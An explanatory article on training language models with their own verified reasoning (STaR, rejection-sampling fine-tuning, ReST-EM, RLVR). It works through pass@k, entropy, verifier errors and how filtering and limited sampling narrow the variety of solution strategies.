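# Training language models on their own correct reasoning: why the gains level off and what diversity methods do about it

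## Background: reasoning paths, verifiers and repeated sampling

Large language models can get better at mathematics and programming by training on their own solutions. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training then makes responses like the successful ones more probable. The process can be repeated with the improved model, and it requires problems and a way to check answers but no human-written solutions. An early version, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) of 2022, fine-tuned a model in rounds on its own correct solutions. Later versions use online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually as it produces new attempts. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi report in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, that it now underpins most open reasoning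 models.

These loops improve models, but *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) found that the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. The correct solutions also tend to use the same few familiar approaches, which matters because each new round can learn only from what the model samples. Researchers disagree about how much harm this narrowing does, and about whether such training ever produces solutions that the model could not reach at the start. Understanding that disagreement requires a few definitions and some basic probability.

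### A model as a distribution over reasoning paths

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole response y to a problem x is the product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

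For any given problem, the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it might give. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed this way is called the policy, and one complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

A response to a reasoning problem usually consists of a reasoning path (the text of the intermediate steps) and a final answer. For example, there are several ways to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. One path pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, which gives 25 pairs worth 100 each. Another adds up all the numbers from 1 to 99 and subtracts the even ones, which gives 4,950 − 2,450. A third uses the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n², so the answer is 50². All three paths reach 2,500, but each uses a different strategy, or underlying approach. Many differently worded paths can also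 use the same strategy.

How varied the samples are depends partly on temperature. Before applying softmax, the sampler divides each logit z by a number T:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so writes the same response to a given prompt every time.

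Greedy decoding can be much less accurate than sampling many reasoning paths and voting on the answer, even when a question has only one right answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 paths per problem from Google's PaLM-540B and took the most common final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct paths, even when they differ, agree on an answer more often than wrong ones do. But temperature only adds randomness token by token, and Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* that repeated sampling often yields near duplicates rather than different ideas.

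### Fine-tuning, verifiers and entropy

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example responses. It minimises the loss −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which raises the probability of each token in the example given the prompt x and the tokens before it. The loss doesn't depend on where the examples came from, so they can be the model's own outputs. Because probabilities sum to one, making the examples more likely lowers the total probability of all other responses.

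A verifier selects attempts by automatically checking each one and giving it a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. For mathematics, it typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a key; for code, it runs unit tests; for formal proofs, it runs a proof checker such as Lean. Answer matching ignores the reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reach the right number through flawed steps, and a loop that keeps every correct answer will train on those too.

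Verifiers also make outright mistakes. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Unit tests make the opposite mistake and accept incorrect code. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accept 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejects, although only about half of those samples were wrong on inspection. Passing a verifier is still good evidence that an answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound.

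Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is, in nats. An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 90/10 split has 0.325, and certainty has zero. Training on correct answers can raise entropy as well as lower it. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which correct responses start with probability 0.1. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 as training lifts that probability to 0.5, then falls as the probability climbs to 0.9.

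An entropy figure also means little unless we know which distribution it describes. Wu and colleagues found that in some models, the average entropy per token rose during RLVR while the entropy of the final answers fell. The relevant distribution for variety of ideas is over strategies, which is hard to measure because someone has to decide which paths count as the same strategy.

### Counting success over repeated attempts

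The standard measure of what a model can find by repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. On one problem a single attempt had a 0.005 chance of success. That is close to hopeless for one try, yet 100 tries would succeed about 39% of the time.

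Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, and the fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct attempt. With ten attempts, one of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 126/252 and the estimate is 0.5, because a random half of the attempts contains the one success half the time. Substituting c/n for p gives 0.41, and this shortcut is too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the subset formula is unbiased, and that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k. At n = k the estimate is noisy, because it is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times k attempts.

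Temperature complicates comparisons because the best setting depends on how many samples are drawn. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps more when there are many samples.

At large k, average pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems solved at least once within a given number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage at up to 10,000 attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, picking an answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model improved accuracy only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Coverage is therefore the accuracy a user would get with a perfect verifier, which most users don't have. It matters in training because a training loop does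 have a verifier, and coverage is the share of problems with at least one successful attempt to learn from.

High coverage can overstate a model's reasoning ability. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, reached a correct final answer on 57% of the MATH problems within 10,000 attempts, up from 0.27% with one. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. On programming problems, where guessing is much harder, every Pythia model scored zero.

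### How pass@1 and pass@64 move apart

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at once. Two problems are enough to show it:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Before training, 64 attempts almost certainly solve the first problem and solve the second about 73% of the time. After training, they solve the first but never the second. The trained model does better up to k = 6, and the starting model does better from k = 7.

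*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports a real pair of problems that behaved this way. Both came from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After long RLVR training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Pass@1 over the pair rose from 0.11 to 0.41, while pass@64 fell from almost exactly 1 to 0.5.

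One pair of problems can't show what happens on average, and Yang warns against reading too much into published curves. Of nine public RLVR models tested at the usual limits on response length, only one narrowly showed a statistically supported crossover, which did not survive correction for multiple tests. With a longer limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models did cross and two larger ones showed no supported loss. In other cases the trained model stays ahead. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model trained to write formal program specifications beat its starting point at every k up to 256. At k = 256, it reached 96.3%, compared with 85.7% before training.

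The pattern also occurs outside self-training. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written solutions for 100 passes over the data. The share of problems it solved in one guess improved more or less steadily, but the share it solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few passes and then fell. They attribute the drop to overconfidence, which keeps the model from exploring much of the solution space.

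### One problem, three strategies

Averages over problems don't show what happens within a single problem. Suppose a problem has three correct strategies, and a model's attempt succeeds by strategy A with probability 0.16, by B with 0.03 and by C with 0.01, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.80. (For the sum of odd numbers, A could be pairing, B subtraction and C the n² rule.) Pass@1 is 0.20. Among correct attempts, 80% use A, 15% use B and 5% use C. This distribution has an entropy of 0.61 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split.

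The chance that a correct attempt by each strategy turns up at least once depends heavily on the number of samples:

| Strategy | Probability per attempt | In 8 attempts | In 64 attempts | In 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| B | 0.03 | 22% | 86% | over 99% |
| C | 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 92% |

Eight attempts per problem is realistic for training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, scores each rollout against others for the same problem, and Yang ran it with groups of 4, 8 and 16. A group of eight contains at least one correct attempt 83% of the time, but C appears in only about one group in thirteen. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces the loss of coverage to problems like this one, where heavy sampling finds rare correct paths that a training group usually misses.

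The verifier gives A, B and C the same reward. If training moved the whole 0.20 onto A, pass@k on this problem would not change at any k. The harm would appear on other problems where A fails. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, formalises this by treating the policy as a set of weights wⱼ over strategies that many problems share. If strategy j solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ, the success rate on x is Σⱼ wⱼqₓⱼ. Shifting weight from C to A therefore lowers the success rate on any problem that only C can solve. Real models need not share strategies across problems this rigidly, but the formalisation explains how training on one problem could lower the success rate on another.

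C is rare but not absent. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite response has one too, as Wu and colleagues note, unless the sampler cuts off the tail. Brown and colleagues observe that any such model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. The zero in the two-problem table is therefore an idealisation. In practice, a limited number of samples will usually miss a very rare solution. Yang calculates that 256 attempts find a solution of probability 0.01 about 92% of the time, but one of probability 0.0001 only 2.5% of the time. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of finding the rarer solution is about 0.08%.

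If n independent attempts all fail, p may still be above zero, but with 95% confidence it is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That bound is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.037% for 8,192. Labiad and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems on which a 32-billion-parameter model had failed all 128 attempts. Fresh batches of 128 attempts from the same model solved about 19.5% of them. So a problem described as a "frontier problem", meaning one that the current model solves very rarely or never, should be reported with the number of attempts sampled.

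Raising C, the probability that a sampled response is correct, from 0.01 to 0.50 would add no response the model couldn't already produce, but someone who drew only a few samples would see what looked like a new ability. Raising it from 0.0001 would look even more impressive, but the model would rarely produce a correct response to train on.

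## How the rejection-sampling loop works

The simplest way to train a model on its own correct reasoning is a rejection-sampling loop, which alternates between sampling solutions and fine-tuning on the correct ones. Before this method was applied to language models, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a similar loop, called expert iteration, to train a program for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slow tree search, the expert, explores the promising ones and finds better moves than the network does alone. The network is then trained to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. By comparison, doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate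 of only 56%.

Language-model loops keep the imitation step but usually replace the tree search with plain sampling and an answer check. Anthony and colleagues point out that a search can find strong moves far from anything the apprentice would play. An answer check, however, can only choose among solutions the model has already written.

### STaR, step by step

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a pretrained model M, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include the reasoning. Each round has four steps:

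1. **Generation.** The current model attempts every problem once, by greedy decoding. The worked examples sit in the prompt to show it the format, a technique known as few-shot prompting.
2. **Rationalization.** The model gets a second prompt for the problems it failed, this time with the correct answer as a hint, and writes reasoning that leads to that answer.
3. **Filtering.** The loop keeps every solution, hinted or not, whose final answer is correct. It deletes the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
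4. **Fine-tuning.** Training starts again from the original M, using the solutions from this round, and produces the model for the next one.

The loop repeats until accuracy stops improving.

Rationalization lets the model learn from problems it failed to solve, which would otherwise contribute nothing to training. Without it, improvement ends once the model stops solving new problems. The model receives the correct answer as a hint, so it samples reasoning given both the problem and its answer, instead of the problem alone. In one demonstration, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The answer "grocery cart" is marked as correct, and the reasoning that follows supports it.

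Restarting from M is meant to prevent overfitting. It also means that gains carry over between rounds only through the data. The third model is better than the second because a better model generated its training set.

### Why the filter is a policy gradient

Discarding wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest looks like a heuristic, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning. Let R(y) be the verifier's 0/1 reward for response y. The model's expected reward on problem x is its probability of success:

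J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

Training changes p but not R. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The gradient of expected reward is the average of R∇log p over the model's own responses, where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives that response. Sampling can therefore estimate it. Suppose two of eight sampled responses are correct. The six failures contribute nothing because R = 0, so the estimate is one eighth of the sum of ∇log p for the two successes. Supervised fine-tuning on those two responses moves the model in the same direction, because its loss is −log p. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that, in general, fine-tuning on valid solutions only has the same update direction as REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient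 algorithm, with a 0/1 reward.

The match is exact only while the samples come from the model being updated. After the first gradient step they are slightly out of date, and STaR takes many steps on each batch. Greedy decoding also makes the match inexact. Its estimate is less noisy than one from random sampling, but it is biased because greedy decoding always picks the model's most likely next token.

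The derivation also makes clear how little the loop learns from failure, since a wrong response receives no direct push downwards.

### What STaR achieved

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions with five options about everyday life, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems described earlier.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
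|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the full STaR method almost matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The reported STaR score is the best reached before accuracy levelled off, so it may slightly overstate the method's performance.

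Rationalization helped much more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. The final CommonsenseQA model was trained on unaided solutions to 78.2% of the problems and hinted solutions to another 8.5%. On GSM8K, hinted solutions added only 0.5%. Rationalization helped most clearly on a third task, adding long numbers with the carrying written out. One round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

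The starting model must be able to produce some correct reasoning. The loop did not work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

STaR assumes that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that doesn't. That is true on average, but with five-option questions it is easy to be right by luck. If GPT-J, with its few-shot accuracy of 36.6%, either answered a question reliably or picked an option at random, it would answer about 21% of the questions reliably and get another 16% right by chance. More than 40% of the solutions in the first training set would then have reached the correct answer by luck. Real errors aren't purely random, but the filter clearly lets in a lot of bad reasoning.

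Zelikman and colleagues give examples of faulty reasoning that ended in the correct answer. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs to its home. The model's reasoning was that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer is therefore "tree". Another question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model's reasoning supported the airport, but its final answer was "train station", the official answer. The second error came from experiments that left hints in some of the training examples. The model had apparently learned to treat the hinted answer as always right, whatever the reasoning before it.

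On GSM8K, when the trained model used far fewer steps than the human-written solution, it typically reached the right answer by luck, but some of its shorter solutions were real improvements. An answer check rewards both kinds equally. In one of the improvements, the problem describes a delivery man who has 180 bottles of various drinks and gives half of each kind to the first house. The human solution counts each kind separately and takes seven steps, while the trained model divided 180 by 2.

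This flaw also explains why sampling more solutions at a higher temperature until one is correct worked poorly as an alternative to hints. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those from STaR without rationalization. The extra randomness made it much more likely that a correct answer would follow incorrect reasoning, and training on such reasoning prevented the model from generalising. On addition, the written steps gradually became meaningless and progress stopped.

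Hints have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rationalization substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, and they left it out of their method.

### Many solutions per problem

A year after STaR, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which succeeded with the opposite approach to sampling. RFT first fine-tunes a model on GSM8K's human-written solutions. That model then writes 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7. RFT discards solutions with a wrong answer or a calculation that fails a check in Python, then keeps one solution to each problem for each distinct list of equations. It adds these to the human solutions and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on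 the combined set, without repeating the process.

The gains depended on the size of the model, here from Meta's first LLaMA family:

| | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on human solutions | 35.9% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy after RFT | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per problem, out of 100 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct equation lists per problem | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

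The largest model, with 33B parameters, wrote the most correct solutions but gained nothing from training on them. Yuan and colleagues blame a lack of variety, because the model had overfitted the training questions and kept producing the same calculations. It could still gain from extra data when that data included solutions it rarely wrote itself, and it improved to 57.9% when trained on solutions pooled from five models of different sizes. That experiment was not pure self-training, since other models wrote some of the solutions.

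Keeping only one correct solution per equation list gave similar accuracy to keeping them all, and did better for three of four models. Finding new equation lists also took many samples. For the 7B model, going from one sample per problem to 100 raised the average number of distinct lists only from 1.17 to 5.25. These counts overstate the variety of strategies, because the method treats 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different.

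Two differences may explain why a temperature of 0.7 helped RFT when it had hurt STaR. RFT's sampling model had already learned from human solutions, so its reasoning was probably sounder to begin with. The calculation check also removed some of the faulty reasoning paths that an answer check would accept.

### ReST-EM: the loop as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues combined many samples per problem with repeated rounds. They named their method ReST-EM after the earlier method Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) and expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure that handles a problem with no direct solution by alternating between two easier ones.

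The hard problem here is to maximise the log-probability of success, log p(success | x), which involves a sum over every possible response. EM introduces a second distribution over responses, q, and uses a lower bound:

log p(success | x) ≥ E_q[log p(success | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term measures how far q is from the model's distribution p. Each round improves the bound in two steps.

The E-step holds the model fixed and finds the best q. With a 0/1 reward, the first term is minus infinity if q gives any probability to a wrong response, so q must give every wrong response zero probability. The closest such distribution to the model is the model's own distribution with the wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one: q(y | x) ∝ R(y) p(y | x). Sampling from the model and discarding wrong responses draws from this distribution, which is why the procedure is called rejection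 sampling. In the earlier example with strategies A, B and C, q leaves each strategy's share of the correct attempts unchanged.

The M-step holds q fixed and moves the model towards it by minimising −E_q[log p(y | x)], which is supervised fine-tuning on the kept solutions.

If both steps are exact, the bound never falls. In practice, the loop draws a limited number of samples and fits the model to them imperfectly, so the bound can fall. The guarantee also covers only the training problems, so accuracy on new problems can still get worse.

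The three methods made different choices:

| | STaR | RFT | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions sampled per problem | 1, by greedy decoding | 100, at temperature 0.7 | 32 or 64, at temperature 0.7 |
| Solutions kept per problem | 1 | One per equation list | Up to 10 |
| Hints on failed problems | Yes | No | No |
| Human solutions in the training set | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning starts from | Original model | Original model | Original model |
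| Rounds | Until accuracy levels off | 1 | Up to 3 |

The cap of 10 solutions per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the training set. In 32 attempts, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 29 correct solutions, but the cap limits it to 10. A problem with a 5% success rate yields one or two. Strict EM would go further and give every solved problem equal weight, since q sums to one for each. A later paper, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), set no cap and kept every distinct correct solution to 100 counting problems. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions.

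Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model each round with continuing from the previous round's model, as ReST does. The two did about equally well on APPS, a set of programming problems used for training, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

### What repeated rounds added

The main experiments used PaLM 2, a family of Google models, on competition mathematics (MATH) and the introductory problems in APPS. Singh and colleagues tested whether several rounds work better than one large round. On MATH, the larger model, PaLM 2-L, reached 40.3% after a single round with three times the usual number of samples. With the usual number in each round, it reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Samples from an improved model were therefore slightly more useful than extra samples from the original, but the runs were too expensive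 to repeat, so the noise in these scores is unknown.

On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the authors suspect overfitting. APPS had 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human ones. The authors compared the two using training sets with one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH problems. They suggest that the model's own solutions may be easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would naturally produce.

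The most important result for the question of narrowing is that, after ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k tested, although the gap was usually widest at k = 1. This suggests that not every such loop sacrifices coverage for single-attempt accuracy, since that should have made the pass@k curves cross or at least meet. Majority voting over 64 samples also improved, from 44.02% to 48.82% on MATH.

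This result counts against the claim that rejection-sampling loops always narrow what a model can solve. But pass@k doesn't measure whether the model kept a wide range of strategies on each problem. ReST-EM also ran for only a few rounds, capped the number of solutions per problem, and restarted training from the base model each round. A longer loop without those precautions might behave differently.

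### Where rejection sampling is used now

These results come from GPT-J, LLaMA and PaLM 2, which are far behind current models. Rejection sampling is still used, but as one stage in a longer process that usually includes online reinforcement learning. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) describe RFT as widely used, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning, and cite the reports on Qwen3, Kimi and GLM-5. In *GLM-5* (2026), for example, rejection sampling supplies logical-reasoning data for the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

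Rejection sampling can also come between two stages of reinforcement learning, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Once the first stage had converged, the developers sampled from the model and kept about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the fine-tuning then started again from the base model, as in STaR. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a model that controls physical agents, with four attempts per question and about a million examples after filtering. These systems use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, then rejection sampling to transfer it to a fresh copy of the model.

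The benefit of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the average mathematics score rose from 60.37 to 62.24 with the addition of both rejection sampling and a second stage of reinforcement learning, so some of the gain could come from the extra reinforcement learning.

When the loop is used as a warm-up, it usually runs for one round. *T²PO* (2026) uses it for agents that act over many turns. Untrained models often produce malformed actions, which destabilise reinforcement learning, so the method first fine-tunes the model for one pass on its own high-scoring attempts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models for weather reporting, is much more selective than RFT was. It keeps at most two successful attempts per question and prefers those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text.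 This should teach the model to make fewer errors and work more concisely, but it also limits the variety of the training data.

A warm-up may mostly teach the form of a good response. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), fine-tuning on eight corrupted examples that preserved only the form of reasoning before running GRPO led to a better final result than GRPO alone. Across the warm-ups tested, accuracy before GRPO had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy after it.

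The same filter can select solutions from a different model. *Marathoner* (2026) used successful attempts by Kimi K3 to train the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. This is distillation rather than self-training, and the student can learn approaches it would never have sampled.

Chaudhry offers some evidence for why rejection sampling now tends to play a supporting role. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 73 counting problems that it solved some of the time, then tested it on new ones. Before this training, the model scored 67.3%. One round of RFT left it at 66.9%, even after a search for good settings, and three rounds raised it to 70.1%. GRPO reached 77.8%. Sampling from an updated model therefore closed about 30% of the gap between one round of RFT and GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO also learning from failed attempts, or from it updating the sampling model 300 times instead of three.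 The experiment covers one artificial task and can't separate these explanations.

A rejection-sampling loop can update the sampling model more often than this. *WHALE* (2026) describes a version that samples a batch, trains on the correct attempts and updates the sampling model before sampling the next batch. By the derivation above, this version is close to REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward.

Long loops of the older kind can still produce large gains when a model starts out weak. Corrêa and colleagues ran five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on planning puzzles, using 1,000 tasks in each of three domains and a program that checked the plans. Each round added newly solved tasks to those from earlier rounds and kept only the shortest plan for each task. Unlike in RFT, keeping several solutions per task made the results worse. The number of solved tasks roughly tripled in two domains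 and rose fivefold in the third. In the block-stacking puzzles, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the final model found many with up to 35.

The test tasks were the same as the training tasks, so the model may have remembered some of the plans. But it had to solve a task once without help before its plan for that task could enter the training set. Progress was fast for the first three rounds and slower after that.

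## Why filtering on correct answers reaches a fixed point

Progress in these loops slows even when nothing goes wrong, because a filter can only remove responses. Once every response to a problem passes the check, the filter removes nothing, and another round of training leaves the model unchanged. An idealised loop reaches this point in one round and keeps every correct strategy. Real loops take longer and lose some strategies, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the verifier.

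### The ideal loop stops after one round

Suppose a loop could carry out both steps of ReST-EM perfectly, with unlimited samples and exact fitting. If the policy p succeeds on problem x with probability P, the E-step leaves the distribution

q(y | x) = R(y) p(y | x) / P

The M-step then chooses the new policy p′ to minimise −E_q[log p′(y | x)], which equals the entropy of q plus KL(q ‖ p′). The entropy doesn't depend on p′, and the KL term is zero, its minimum, only when p′ = q. So the new policy is the old one with the wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the correct ones multiplied by 1/P.

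In the earlier example, strategies A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01, so P is 0.20 and the update multiplies each probability by five, giving 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. In the second round P is 1, so nothing changes. A is still 16 times as common as C, and a fourth strategy that the model never used would still have probability zero.

In this ideal case, filtering doesn't reduce variety, and it even makes rare strategies easier to find. The chance that eight attempts include C rises from about 8% to 34%.

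Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive the same update in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* and point out that it can't describe practice, because it would give any starting model perfect accuracy on the training problems after one round. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that repeated rounds with imperfect fitting still converge to q, the fully correct policy closest to the starting model, as long as the fitting errors add up to a finite total. But the proof requires a family of models with a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack, and it doesn't cover errors that come from small samples.

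### A limited sample loses strategies

With 32 attempts at the problem, the loop misses C with probability 0.99³² = 0.72 and B with probability 0.97³² = 0.38. It misses both about 27% of the time, and then every solution in the training set uses A. If the model fits that set exactly, the probabilities of B and C drop to zero and later rounds can't raise them.

Losses like this accumulate over rounds. Let D be the chance that two correct solutions, drawn at random from the model, use different strategies. With shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, D = 1 − (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.335. Now suppose the loop keeps n solutions each round and fits them exactly. Drawing two solutions from the new model amounts to picking twice from the n kept ones, with replacement. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same solution, so the strategies match. Otherwise the picks are two independent draws from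 the old model, which differ with probability D. The expected value after one round is therefore

D′ = (1 − 1/n) D

The 32 attempts yield 6.4 correct solutions on average, so n = 6 is a reasonable choice for the example:

| Solutions kept per round | Start | After 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.335 | 0.279 | 0.194 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.117 |
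| 100 | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.303 |

These figures are an idealised illustration, not a forecast for any real loop. They assume exact fitting and a separate distribution for each problem.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. Gilestro (2026) shows in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that refitting a distribution to n of its own samples is exactly the standard Wright–Fisher model of drift. The textbook derivation in *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, implies that variety halves in about 0.69n rounds when n is large.

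On average, though, drift leaves each strategy's share unchanged from round to round, so it doesn't favour the common one. If 1,000 problems all started with the 80/15/5 split and the loop ran indefinitely, about 800 would end up with only A, 150 with only B and 50 with only C. Each problem would lose its variety, but the solutions taken together would be as mixed as before. Drift can therefore explain why a model settles on one strategy for each problem, but not why it would settle on the same strategy for all of them.

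Trained networks also depart from pure drift. In Gilestro's experiments, small sequence-generating networks lost variety more slowly than drift predicts because they gave some probability to items missing from their training samples. An image generator lost variety faster than drift predicts, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. In a language model, softmax keeps the probability of a lost strategy above zero, but the strategy may be too rare to be sampled again.

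### What shared parameters and restarts change

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem. The simplified model in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* goes further and uses a single set of strategy weights wⱼ for all problems. This nearly eliminates drift, because a thousand problems with six solutions each provide 6,000 samples of the same weights. Halving the variety by drift alone would then take more than 4,000 rounds.

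But now the filter does favour some strategies. If sⱼ is the average success rate of strategy j over the training problems, then exact fitting gives

w′ⱼ ∝ wⱼ sⱼ

Suppose the model uses A and C equally often, and A succeeds on 60% of attempts while C succeeds on 20%. The model will use A 75% of the time after one round, 90% after two, and 96% after three. Average accuracy rises each round, but the model gets worse at any problem that only C can solve. Drift can't produce this kind of narrowing, in which one approach takes over across problems. Real models can usually recognise the kind of problem they face and choose a strategy to suit it, so they should fall between the two extremes.

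STaR, RFT and ReST-EM all restart fine-tuning from the original model. If fine-tuning fit the data exactly, restarting would make no difference, because the result would depend only on the data, which the latest model generates. In practice, fine-tuning preserves some of the original model's behavior, including some probability of using strategies that are missing from the latest data.

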